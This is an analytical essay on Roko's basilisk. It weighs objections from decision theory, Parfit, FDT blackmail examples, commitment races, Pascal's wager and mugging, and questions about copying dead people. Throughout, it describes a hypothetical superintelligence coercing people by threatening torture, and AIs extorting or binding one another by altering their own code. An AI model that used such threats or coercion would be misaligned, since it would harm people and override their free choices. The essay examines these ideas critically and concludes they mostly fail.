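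The formula also gives this reply some support. Suppose the probability that people comply is 50 percent if the AI will punish and 49 percent if it won't. The AI then gains by punishing if *G* is more than 50 times *c*. A later LessWrong post defended the basilisk along similar lines, arguing that people need to understand only the part of a superintelligent mind's reasoning that determines whether it will punish. The author thought this part was simple enough for a human to follow.

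So the knowledge requirement is a matter of degree, and Yudkowsky's comparison with Cthulhu may make it sound stricter than it is. But even a small difference between *p* and *q* requires some evidence about the other agent. A blush is informative because the other person is present and people have seen others blush before. A donor in 2010 had never observed a superintelligence and could not check whether human guesses about one were any better than chance. The commenter who made the point about 90 percent similarity accepted that two agents' decisions might also match by coincidence, but did not see how anyone would learn of the match in time to act on it.

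Understanding one simple argument isn't enough to predict what the AI would do. A person can work out from it what the AI would do if it considered nothing else, but the AI might know of a reason to reject the argument. Humans have already thought of one, which is that bluffing takes fewer resources than carrying out the punishment.

Rough similarity can also be faked. A participant in the 2015 discussion said they would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma with anyone whose way of thinking they couldn't distinguish from their own. An anonymous opponent replied that in real life they pretended to share this philosophy and would defect. If the two ever met, the first would probably cooperate and get nothing for it. The first user thought such people were rare enough that cooperating was worth the risk. That is reasonable among humans, who have some experience of one another, but a donor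 has no comparable experience of superintelligences. The donor and the AI also face different choices.

### Whether a benevolent AI would torture anyone

These objections apply to a blackmailing AI with any goal. Roko's version faces a further objection because he supposed the AI's goal would be CEV. It is hard to believe that humanity's extrapolated wishes would include torturing anyone for giving too little to charity. An AI that did so would apparently not be following CEV, so the scenario would contradict its own premise.

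In a comment that *Roko's basilisk* quotes, Yudkowsky put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping it exist at "~0". He added that if he had expected this of a particular design, he would have built a different AI. In his 2004 proposal, he wanted forbidding an outcome to require less agreement than bringing one about, so a minority who still strongly objected to torture after long reflection might be enough to prevent it.

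Roko answered that the injustice would be "oh-so-very utilitarian". If torturing a few people brought the AI about sooner, the torture might save far more lives than it ruined, and a utilitarian might accept it. Although people now find the idea repulsive, their extrapolated wishes might be different, as Fred's were.

Roko also had some reason to think his audience would take this seriously. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky had asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an enormous number of people each to get a speck of dust in their eye. He thought it obvious that one should choose the torture. LessWrong users had a slogan for this style of reasoning, "shut up and multiply". In 2015, when RobbBB claimed that SIAI had not endorsed utilitarianism, a commenter replied with only that slogan.

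RobbBB replied that Yudkowsky had endorsed a narrower principle, that two separate harms to different people are exactly twice as bad as one. This principle does not settle how bad blackmail is or whether an AI would ever find that torturing donors was the best way to save lives. It also does not imply that humanity's extrapolated wishes would be utilitarian, since CEV takes its values from people in general. Roko's argument needed further claims on both points, but he did not defend them.

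Even a utilitarian AI could probably find a better incentive than punishment. One commenter on RobbBB's post expected a future AI to reward people who had helped make the world safer, perhaps with a basic income of $2 million instead of $1 million, or by naming a street after them. The commenter compared this to a pension for a dead soldier's family. A benevolent AI would prefer rewards even if they worked slightly less well, because it would want to make people happier rather than torture them.

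The objection from values is strong against the AI in Roko's post, but it does not apply to a failed attempt at CEV or to an AI with some other goal. In some later versions of the argument, the AI does not follow CEV and has no concern for human welfare. Such an AI would still use fewer resources by bluffing than by carrying out the punishment, and its potential victims would still know very little about how it reasoned. These versions also do not support Roko's conclusion that SIAI should choose a different goal for its Friendly AI.

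### Who has assessed the argument

Most of the people who have examined Roko's argument in detail are LessWrong users and RationalWiki editors. Yudkowsky wrote the best-known objections, but he was defending his own decision theory and plan for a Friendly AI. He also withheld some objections, so nobody else can judge them.

Academic work on the argument is scarce. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, published in the religious studies journal *Implicit Religion*, seems to be an exception. It considers thought experiments about the Singularity as a form of religion, and its sources include the Slate article and comments by Yudkowsky on Reddit and LessWrong.

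Academics have written more about the decision theories behind the argument, but their work doesn't settle whether an AI would carry out the threat. RobbBB wrote in 2015 that nobody had formally shown which theories would allow agents to blackmail each other acausally. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares analysed blackmail from the victim's side, using the example of Fiona, an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) and refuses to pay.

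## Does refusing to give in remove the threat?

Fiona's refusal rests on an argument that is older than FDT. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Blackmailers threaten people only when they expect the threat to change what those people do.
2. A blackmailer who predicts people accurately will see that a committed refuser is not going to change.
3. Accurate blackmailers therefore leave committed refusers alone.

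Yudkowsky first applied this to acausal blackmail in his angry reply to Roko in July 2010. He described "an obvious equilibrium" in which people make every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. (In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.) He thought the policy should be obvious, although proving it would require a more developed version of TDT.

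Derek Parfit had described the general idea in 1984. He imagined people who can see each other's characters perfectly. Some are "threat-fulfillers", who carry out their threats even when doing so harms them, and others are "threat-ignorers", who never give in. A threat-fulfiller would not threaten a threat-ignorer, because the threat would fail and carrying it out would hurt them both.

In Parfit's story, two people share a desert island, and one uses a bomb to make the other work as a slave. The slave becomes a threat-ignorer and goes free. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, the bomb's owner threatens to blow up the island unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore the threat over the coconut. Much of the later argument about FDT and blackmail is about whether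 he was right.

### The blackmail letter

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once started, the program sends the victim a letter, and the blackmailer can't stop it. She wants the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Her predictions are always correct.

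Carl, who follows causal decision theory, and Eve, who follows evidential decision theory, both pay. Once the program is running, they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she picks people like them. Both would have paid beforehand for a way to commit themselves to refusing.

If Fiona's decision procedure responds to such a letter by paying, the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and Fiona loses $1,000. If it responds by refusing, the blackmailer foresees that and sends nothing. Fiona sees that refusing is better, so she would refuse even with the letter in her hand.

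She does the same if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, as long as they are rare enough. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09 percent of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so Fiona refuses. The two costs are equal at an error rate of 0.1 percent. At 0.11 percent, refusing costs $1,100 on average and Fiona pays. (The paper gives this last rate as 0.011 percent, apparently a misprint, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

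The paper also describes a letter that resembles blackmail but contains no threat. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. Eve pays, because paying would be evidence that her house has no termites. Carl and Fiona refuse, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If one house in 100 has them, Carl and Fiona lose $10,000 on average, all from termite damage. Eve loses $10,990 on average, because she also pays $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100.

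The threat to publish is the case that matters for Roko's argument. Fiona succeeds in that case because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the blackmailer threatens only people who will pay, which makes the first premise of the argument true by definition. If the blackmailer started the program against everyone, refusing would cost Fiona $1,000,000 for certain, and by the same calculation Fiona would pay.

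### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In 2018 he published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin them. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. The victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else.

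Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. People who refuse to pay may receive fewer blackmail letters, but this victim has already received one and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

He accepts that it is useful to be known as a refuser, and that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole life might have good reason to build one that refuses. But he sees that as a separate question from what the victim should do now. He also points out that an agent can be a refuser without following FDT. A proud man who would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than submit has good reason to refuse even under CDT, and blackmailers who know this about him will stay away. The engineer could get the same protection by making a CDT agent vengeful.

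Defenders of FDT reply that the victim is wrong to treat the letter's arrival as a fixed fact, since the blackmailer decided whether to send it by predicting how the victim would respond. A LessWrong user called dxu argued that someone reasoning about the letter cannot assume that they are the real victim, because they might be the hypothetical victim in the blackmailer's prediction. If they pay, the letter is almost certainly real, but if they refuse, the blackmailer probably foresaw it and never sent one.

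Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. He thought he understood dxu's point, but he found no argument that it should affect a rational choice.

Another reader commented in January 2019 that a refuser could never receive the letter from an infallible blackmailer and would seldom receive it from a very reliable one. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He preferred to compare how well agents do once they face a given problem, however they came to face it. By that test, the person who pays $1 does far better than the person who is ruined. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the right one, and his opponents can't prove theirs either.

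### Which blackmailers exist

Even someone who accepts FDT should not refuse every blackmailer. As an illustration, suppose that giving in costs 10 and that the threatened harm costs 100. Every blackmailer threatens a person who is known to pay, but only a share *q* of them threaten a person who is known to refuse. The payer loses 10 per blackmailer, and the refuser loses 100*q* on average. Refusing is better if

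100*q* < 10,

or in other words if *q* is below 0.1.

If 4 in every 100 blackmailers misjudge refusers and threaten them by mistake, the refuser loses 4 on average and is better off than the payer. If another 10 threaten everyone, *q* rises to 0.14, the refuser loses 14 on average, and paying is better. Refusing works best against blackmailers who predict well and would lose by carrying out their threats. It doesn't deter the sadist who enjoys blowing up cars, or the baron who can sell the countess's letters to a tabloid. It may also fail against someone who wants to make an example of a refuser for other victims.

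More generally, *q* has to be smaller than the cost of paying divided by the cost of the threatened harm. In the FDT paper's example, that is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or the 0.1 percent found above. Schwarz's example requires a much smaller *q*. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, Fiona refuses to pay the $1 only if fewer than one refuser in a million gets a letter. She would pay a blackmailer who is wrong about one refuser in a thousand, and Schwarz would agree with her.

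Under the same formula, a policy of refusal gives less protection as the threatened harm gets worse. If a blackmailer threatens torture, even a very small *q* might make refusing the worse choice. To defeat Roko's argument, the argument from refusal therefore needs support from the objections to the AI's motive for punishing anyone. The calculation also assumes that giving in makes the victim safe, but a person guessing at the wishes of an AI that doesn't exist can't know that.

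### Commitment races

If Fiona would pay a blackmailer who threatens everyone, a blackmailer who knows this has a reason to commit to threatening everyone. Fiona could resolve to refuse even that blackmailer, hoping that nobody would then bother to make the commitment. But her resolve helps only if the blackmailer takes it into account before committing. The same problem arises in the dispute over the baron and the countess, where each side wants the other to treat its tactic as fixed.

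The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the general difficulty in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considered agents that care only about the future consequences of their actions and ignore how they came to face their present options. He called them "bullies" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Whichever of two such agents commits first can coerce the other, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

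As with the baron and the countess, being "first" means deciding before working out what the other agent has done, regardless of clock time. An AI could therefore gain by committing early in its own thinking, but at that point it understands little about the world or other agents and is most likely to commit to something foolish.

If both sides commit without knowing about each other, they can end up in a conflict where neither will back down. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently, and when they meet many years later, they go to war.

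This could happen between agents that both mean to be fair. Suppose two players can share $10, but the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get, or about $6.67 for the first and $3.33 for the second. Economists take both rules seriously. But if the first player has committed to rejecting anything below $6.67, and the second anything below $5, their demands add up to $11.67 and neither gets anything.

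Kokotajlo considered the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. He replied that the pressure to commit early would push them to act before they had thought it through. People rarely fight to the death over such things, but they also find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI might do so by altering its own code. He gave the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asked readers to imagine how badly that would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked.

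### Answering an unfair demand at random

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who appears to be committed. His example was an ultimatum game in which he and another player have $10 to divide, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If he refuses the other player's demand, both get nothing. If the other player demands $6, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6.

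At exactly 5/6, the other player would get 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, the same as from a fair demand. With a slightly lower probability, the demand for $6 earns slightly less than a demand for $5 would have done. The same rule covers larger demands:

| Demand | Probability of agreeing | Average for the person demanding | Average for the person answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
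| $6 | just under 5/6 (83%) | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $8 | just under 5/8 (63%) | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
| $9 | just under 5/9 (56%) | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

Committing to the demand beforehand doesn't help the other player, because no demand above $5 pays better than $5. The person answering also does better than someone who rejects every unfair offer and gets nothing from them. If the two players honestly disagree about what is fair, they still reach a deal most of the time.

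The rule extends to blackmail. If the countess refuses more than one time in eleven, Armstrong's baron loses on average by threatening her, so she could pay nine times out of ten and he would still do better to leave her alone. But if he lost only 1 instead of 100 by exposing her, she would have to refuse more than ten times out of eleven. The less a blackmailer has to lose by carrying out the threat, the closer the victim must come to refusing every time. A victim who doesn't know what the blackmailer has to lose can't work out the right probability, and may do best to refuse every time.

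One commenter thought the other player could use Yudkowsky's method against him by deciding that $6 was their fair share and punishing anyone who used $5 as the standard. This would give Yudkowsky a reason to adopt the $6 standard. He replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would not play in a way that rewarded the other side for being more stubborn or sophisticated. If someone was foolish enough to try it on him, he said, he would refuse and they would lose money. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky would lose money too, and saw no reason to expect every superintelligence to share his attitude.

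### What nobody has proved

Yudkowsky did not claim to have solved commitment races. Wei Dai, the inventor of UDT, wrote in the same discussion that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 with little progress. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one particular game into a decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky agreed that there was "some basic structural issue" he did not know how to resolve. He had described properties he thought a solution must have, but had not derived one from first principles.

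No formal result shows that agents with logical decision theories resist all blackmail, or that they give in to it. One LessWrong commenter doubted that either could be proved in general, because the blackmailer and the victim can each make commitments that depend on the other's, and an abstract argument that favoured one could be restated to favour the other. On this view, the outcome depends on the particular agents and their circumstances.

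Such a proof would also need a diagram of everything that depends on the agent's decision procedure. An agent must already have this diagram to apply FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to construct one is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. It is difficult because the agent has to imagine a mathematical function having a different output from its real one. If Fiona's procedure in fact outputs "refuse", then "it outputs 'pay'" is a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz observes that one could then derive both that the blackmailer would send the letter and that she wouldn't.

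The paper's general claim about FDT is also informal. Yudkowsky and Soares had not found a "fair" problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they had no precise definition of fairness. Roughly, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the result depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. If someone copies Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, Fiona always loses and Carl may not. That seems unfair to Fiona, but Yudkowsky and Soares could not say in general how to build an equivalent test for Carl.

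In Schwarz's own counterexample, a man is deciding whether to have children, and he is sure that having them would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children and be miserable, and that a CDT agent in his position would stay childless and content. One commenter objected that the story requires an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way. Schwarz replied that he had never meant the father's choice to match the son's with certainty.

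### The debates of 2025 and 2026

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* had concluded by August 2023 that intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but that the usual arguments for expecting this are overconfident. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted on LessWrong on 12 April 2025, made a bolder claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argued that an agent can resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Both sides would commit to demanding no more than a fair share, and only then simulate each other.

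The author was less certain by the next day, and on 16 April announced a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent might add an exception to its commitment, promising to yield if the other side turned out to be completely immovable. That would protect the agent from disaster but give the other side a reason to be immovable. The plan did not explain why an agent should leave the exception out. The author still hoped for a much more modest result, that the method could stop a small overlap between two sets of demands from turning into a disaster.

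The most direct argument about Roko's scenario came on 26 April 2026, when a LessWrong user argued that acausal extortion might work on humans after all, and that a person needs to understand only a small part of a superintelligence's reasoning for it to work. The user accepted that people who had already committed to ignoring such threats might be safe, but worried about those who heard the advice to do so only after thinking about the threat in depth. The user noted that LessWrong's readers agreed that the threat fails but disagreed about why, and concluded that the question was still open. The post scored −8.

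Before writing it, the user had asked the forum for a decisive argument against acausal extortion. One reader answered that people create an incentive for extortion by acting on the threat and can choose not to, so whether it works is partly up to them. The user asked whether people always have that choice. Another reader said that giving in would attract more extortion, as the Danegeld, the tribute English kings paid to Viking raiders, brought the raiders back for more. A third thought that extortion works only on people who put serious effort into helping an imagined extorter, and that few do, but admitted that this argument was weaker for someone who seemed determined to become a target.

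The user was right that several of these replies leave gaps. But disagreement about the best objection is poor evidence that the threat works, because the objections concern different steps of the argument, and the threat fails if any one of those steps does. Someone who thinks the AI would bluff and someone who thinks no human could predict it both conclude that the threat fails, which is what matters most to a frightened reader.

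Both sides also appealed to "acausal normalcy", an idea of the mathematician Andrew Critch. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong moderator's post of May 2023, quotes him at length. Critch thinks that distant civilisations would mostly reason about which norms nearly everyone could accept, because this would be easier than simulating each other to make deals in pairs. A norm against extortion would be an obvious candidate. Civilisations might also refuse to take part in some kinds of trade at all. The user who posted in April 2026 found this idea comforting but feared that superintelligences might leave humans out of such norms, as humans leave animals out of their own agreements.

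Many researchers who take acausal threats seriously worry about AIs threatening one another. A commenter on the moderator's post agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what would happen once advanced AIs existed, since the same reasons would no longer apply. On 20 April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, published an agenda for work on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it would otherwise be, for instance by making a failed negotiation less destructive.

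### Whether people need a policy of refusing

People are not very good at refusing threats. In the discussion of commitment races, one participant said that believers obey out of fear of hell, heroes in popular films give in to villains, and governments quite often negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. A government cannot do the same for someone who fears an AI that does not exist yet.

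People also cannot reliably bind themselves to a commitment. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless, and he was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself. A binding commitment would have tied him to what he understood about the subject at the time.

But a person doesn't need an unbreakable commitment to avoid rewarding a threat. An AI gains nothing by threatening someone who hears of the threat and carries on as before, whether that person has a theory of rational refusal, is sceptical about the whole idea, or has other things to do. The moderator's post similarly advises people to stop thinking about the subject, because thinking about acausal extortion makes matters worse if it is dangerous, and worrying about it wastes time if it isn't.

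Under FDT, a person can refuse blackmail without having committed to it in advance, so there is no reason to fear having learned this too late. Fiona makes no promise before the letter arrives, and she refuses once she has it. Under CDT, the timing of a commitment can matter a great deal, and a person who already faces a real threat may do best to pay, as Schwarz argued. But his victim has a letter from a real blackmailer who asks for $1 and will keep quiet if paid, while Roko's readers had received no letter and had only imagined what one might contain.

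## Rival AIs, small probabilities and simulated copies

Anyone who can imagine a future AI threatening people can just as easily imagine a rival AI making the opposite demand. Philosophers have long made this objection to Pascal's wager, the argument most often compared with Roko's.

### Pascal's wager

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should devote themselves to God even if they aren't sure God exists. A religious life requires finite sacrifices, while heaven and hell are eternal, so he thought devotion was worthwhile however small the chance that God is real.

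Roko's argument also sets a certain cost against a possible penalty that is far larger. Let *C* be the cost of complying, *D* the harm a person suffers for refusing, and *p* the probability of that harm. Complying is better on average if

*pD* > *C*.

Pascal made *D* infinite, so any *p* above zero was enough. Roko's penalty is terrible but finite, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* points out that his price is higher than Pascal's, since he had in mind all the money a person can spare. Roko's readers therefore had to estimate *p* and see whether it was greater than *C*/*D*. If the punishment is a million times as bad as losing the money, *p* has to be above one in a million.

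Pascal also took hell from Christian teaching, so he didn't need to explain why God would send anyone there. Roko tried to derive the punishment from the AI's goals and decision theory. That gave critics more to attack, including the AI's motive and the donor's ability to predict the AI, but it also gave a worried reader some reason to think this AI was more likely than a made-up monster.

The sceptical guide *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* describes the argument as a "transhumanist Pascal's Wager", and *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* traces its debt to older religious arguments. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, RobbBB objected to the Pascal's Wager label because Roko was not urging people to comply. SIAI could decide what kind of AI to build, whereas nobody can decide what kind of god exists.

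### The many-gods objection

Pascal considered only one god. A different god might punish people for feigning belief in the hope of a reward, and would be hardest on those who took Pascal's advice. RationalWiki gives a similar example for AI, the computer AM in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". AM hates humanity for creating it, so it kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Anyone who expected AM would do best to obstruct AI research, and those who had paid for the research would have the most to fear.

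Suppose that AI A punishes people who don't help and AI B punishes people who do. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that a person will face each of them, and *D* and *E* the harms they would inflict. Helping then changes a person's prospects by

*aD* − *bE* − *C*.

If the two AIs are equally likely and equally cruel, the first two terms cancel and only −*C* remains, so the person has paid without becoming any safer. This doesn't affect the ordinary reasons for giving to SIAI, such as a wish to prevent human extinction.

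The rival need not be as strange as AM. An unfriendly AI that reasoned like Roko's would want to punish people who had tried to prevent its arrival, as SIAI's donors were doing. Under Roko's logic, people therefore face punishment for donating as well as for keeping their money.

According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky made this objection himself in the original discussion, noting that an opposing AI was just as reasonable to postulate as Roko's. The article cites a screenshot of a comment, which must be different from his famous one in capital letters, because the text of that comment in LessWrong's wiki article, also titled *Roko's basilisk*, doesn't mention an opposing AI. If RationalWiki is right, Yudkowsky gave frightened readers one of the best available replies and then deleted it with the rest of the discussion.

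RationalWiki cites a 2020 tweet in which Roko compared his argument to Pascal's wager and said that the many-gods objection refutes it too. It also reports that he had put the danger at about 1 in 500 ten years earlier, so this was a large change of mind.

### Whether the rivals cancel

The two AIs need not be equally likely. The LessWrong user who defended acausal extortion in April 2026 thought that an AI that punishes people for not helping it is a simpler idea than one that punishes people for obeying some other AI. More people have also thought of the first kind. The user also did not expect every possible AI to have an exact opposite. For example, an AI might want to fill the universe with spherical planets made of water, but it is hard to say what an AI with the reverse goal would want.

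A slight difference in probability could be enough to make helping the better choice. If *D* and *E* are equal, helping is better whenever (*a* − *b*)*D* is greater than *C*. If the punishment *D* is a million times as large as *C*, A's probability only has to exceed B's by more than one in a million. Nobody has shown that the probabilities match that closely, so the claim that the threats *must* cancel is too strong.

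But a person who wants to act on the difference has to know which way it goes. Making one AI more likely makes others less likely, so every donation gives some possible AI a grievance. Other AIs might punish people who give in to threats, in order to discourage extortion. The user replied that nobody can foresee a strong chess program's next move, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually value a queen above a pawn. The other person answered that people understand chess and have a lot of experience with it, but that neither is true of superintelligences bargaining with one another.

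I find no better evidence on the user's side than the simplicity of the story, and simplicity is a poor guide here.

A chess program has one goal, which everyone knows beforehand, but a donor doesn't know which AI people will build, what its goals will be, or whether a particular gift makes that AI more likely to be built.

The many-gods objection is weaker against Roko's own AI than against an arbitrary one. RationalWiki's editors note that perhaps 100 billion humans have lived, ask how many different superintelligences are possible, and conclude that any single one is too improbable to think about. But the number of imaginable AIs doesn't determine which are likely, because people will build only a few and won't choose them at random. A donor in 2010 who trusted SIAI's plan had some reason to expect an AI with CEV as its goal, but very little reason to expect that AI to torture anyone.

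*Roko's basilisk* also applies a version of the objection to the AI itself. The AI could never be sure that it was not in a simulation run by a more powerful AI to test whether it would torture people. This might make it hesitate, but the more powerful AI could just as well reward cruelty, so the opposing possibilities cancel out here too.

### Stross's objection

It is even harder to know which AI a gift would help if the AI largely builds itself. Stross raised this problem in February 2013, when he compared blaming today's people for a self-improving AI to blaming Hitler's great-great-grandmother for Hitler.

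This point about guilt would not deter the AI in Roko's argument, which punishes people to influence them, whether or not they deserve it. The comparison is also flawed because Roko's rule covers only people who knew about the risks, and the great-great-grandmother could not have known what was coming.

Stross's point about influence is a stronger objection. Suppose, for illustration, that a gift raises the chance of a certain seed program by one in a billion, and that the seed has a one in a thousand chance of developing into this particular AI. The gift then raises the chance of that AI by one in a trillion, so the AI has correspondingly less to gain from having extracted it.

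SIAI's staff would have disputed the second number. They hoped to design a seed AI whose goals would survive every round of self-improvement, so that its first programmers would determine the final AI's goals. If that is possible, the programmers' influence would be direct. Stross's objection therefore applies better to an ordinary donor than to someone who writes the seed.

### Pascal's mugging

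A very small probability does not make the threat negligible if the imagined harm has no upper limit. Yudkowsky had described this problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, gives a version based on a dialogue by Bostrom. The victim puts the chance that the mugger will keep a promise at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for $20 now and promises $100 quadrillion tomorrow. On average the promise is worth $100, so the victim expects to gain $80 and hands over the money.

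The mugger can repeat this until the victim is broke, or ask for something worse, such as help with bombing a building. Whatever probability the victim names, the mugger can name a finite prize large enough to outweigh it. Roko relied on the same arithmetic when he set 10⁵⁰ lives against odds of one in a billion.

Most people feel sure that the victim should refuse, but it is surprisingly hard to find a rule that says so and has no bad consequences elsewhere. The essay considers several:

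- **Cap the value of any outcome.** If nothing can be worth more than 20 billion, the mugger has to persuade the victim that his odds are better than one in a billion. But an immortal agent that reached its cap would have no reason to do anything more, even eat.
- **Treat very small probabilities as zero.** Someone who ignores chances of 1 in 20 or less will accept a bet on a 20-sided die that pays a penny on any roll from 1 to 19 and costs a fortune on a 20. Lowering the threshold only calls for a die with more sides.
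- **Doubt claims to affect huge numbers of people.** Hanson suggested that a random person is very unlikely to have power over so many others. If a mugger threatens 20 quadrillion people, the chance that he can harm them might be about one in 20 quadrillion. The same rule would make it almost impossible that people today can affect global warming, because trillions of future people may depend on what they do.
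- **Lower the probability in proportion to the promise.** If a prize ten times as large is a tenth as likely, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. The essay prefers this rule.

Hanson's rule would undercut Roko's argument from 10⁵⁰ lives, but if LessWrong's users adopted it, they would also undercut SIAI's appeal for donations, which relied on similar numbers. The rule also barely applies to a threat to torture one person for a very long time. The proportional rule handles that case better, because someone who imagines a punishment twice as bad has found no new evidence for it and should not be twice as worried.

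The user who posted in April 2026 denied that the basilisk was a Pascal's mugging, arguing that people have good reason to expect a superintelligence and no reason to believe a stranger who claims to have a quadrillion dollars. There is good reason to expect a superintelligence, but the punishment is a much more specific prediction, and its probability depends on everything else that would have to be true.

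### A chain of conditions

RationalWiki lists about a dozen assumptions behind the basilisk and cites Yudkowsky's own essays on why such lists matter. Adding details to a story can make it more convincing but never more probable. "An AI will punish donors" is at least as likely as "an AI that follows TDT will punish donors to bring forward its own arrival", although the second sounds better thought out.

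The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each assumes that all the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Illustrative probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single superintelligence gains control of the world | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| Its decision theory allows punishment for past choices to pay | 20% | 1 in 10 |
| Its values permit torturing people who gave too little | 5% | 1 in 200 |
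| People in 2010 could predict it well enough for the threat to influence them | 1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| It prefers punishment to bluffing or rewards | 10% | 1 in 200,000 |
| It can punish a particular reader, or a copy that the reader has reason to care about | 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The result depends heavily on the probabilities chosen. Six conditions at 90 percent each would leave a 53 percent chance. To reach Roko's 1 in 500, the six would have to average about 35 percent, which seems too high for several of them. A long list of conditions therefore doesn't refute the argument by itself, and a critic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. More than one route may also lead to the same outcome, which was Yudkowsky's worry about unknown variants. Ten variants at one in a million each would have a combined probability of at most one in 100,000.

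People are bad at handling chances this small. RationalWiki's editors argue that people tend to give a frightening idea more probability than it deserves simply because somebody has imagined it. Adding the probabilities together shows the error. Only one AI can be the singleton, so the total can't exceed 100 percent, but a person who gave each of 600 different singletons a 1 in 500 chance would reach 120 percent.

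Even a one-in-a-million chance of punishment justifies complying if the punishment is more than a million times as bad as complying and there are no rival AIs. If there are rivals, the choice depends on the difference between two probabilities, each calculated by multiplying several guesses, so an error in any one guess could reverse the decision.

### Could an AI rebuild a dead person?

The last condition in the table is hardest to meet for people who die before the AI arrives, because the AI would have to punish a copy of them.

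RationalWiki's editors doubt that the AI could make an accurate copy of a dead person. That would require an enormous amount of information about the person's brain, most of which disperses as the brain decays. They argue that recovering it would mean reversing entropy, the tendency of ordered things to become disordered. The AI might still have emails, photographs and forum posts, but many different minds could have written the same posts, and the records would not show which one did.

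Predicting what someone will do takes much less detail than copying them. A shopkeeper can guess that a regular customer will buy the usual newspaper without knowing anything about the customer's childhood. An AI might likewise predict whether a person would have donated by using a model far too crude to count as that person. The editors use this difference to argue against the threat. An accurate copy of someone who refuses blackmail would refuse too, they say, so the AI would learn that the threat was useless. If the copy gave in, it would be a copy of somebody else. This argument is a little too neat, because a copy could get one decision wrong and nearly everything else right. But it does show that the AI needs accuracy both to predict the person's decision and to make a copy that counts as that person.

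Good copies would also weaken the motive that RationalWiki's editors give the AI, which is to be built sooner. If it can bring people back to torture them, it can presumably also bring back many of the people it was too late to save, so the delay matters less. This doesn't affect the motive Roko stated, which was to make a good Singularity more likely, because nobody would be there to make copies if humanity died out and no such AI ever existed.

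### Is harm to a copy a reason to act?

The journalist Tom Chivers, quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), explains that a perfect copy of you made by the AI "would essentially be you", so making it amounts to bringing you back to life. Yudkowsky similarly held that a person is a pattern of information, that no instance of the pattern is the original, and that you should care about another instance exactly as you care about yourself. *Roko's basilisk* traces the idea to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list whose members discussed what would happen to identity if minds could be duplicated.

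A person can accept that minds are patterns and still reject Yudkowsky's conclusion. Identical twins start from the same genes and become two people. A copy that wakes up in a torture chamber likewise starts having its own experiences, and the original, who may have died decades before, feels none of them. On this view, the threat gives the original no selfish reason to donate.

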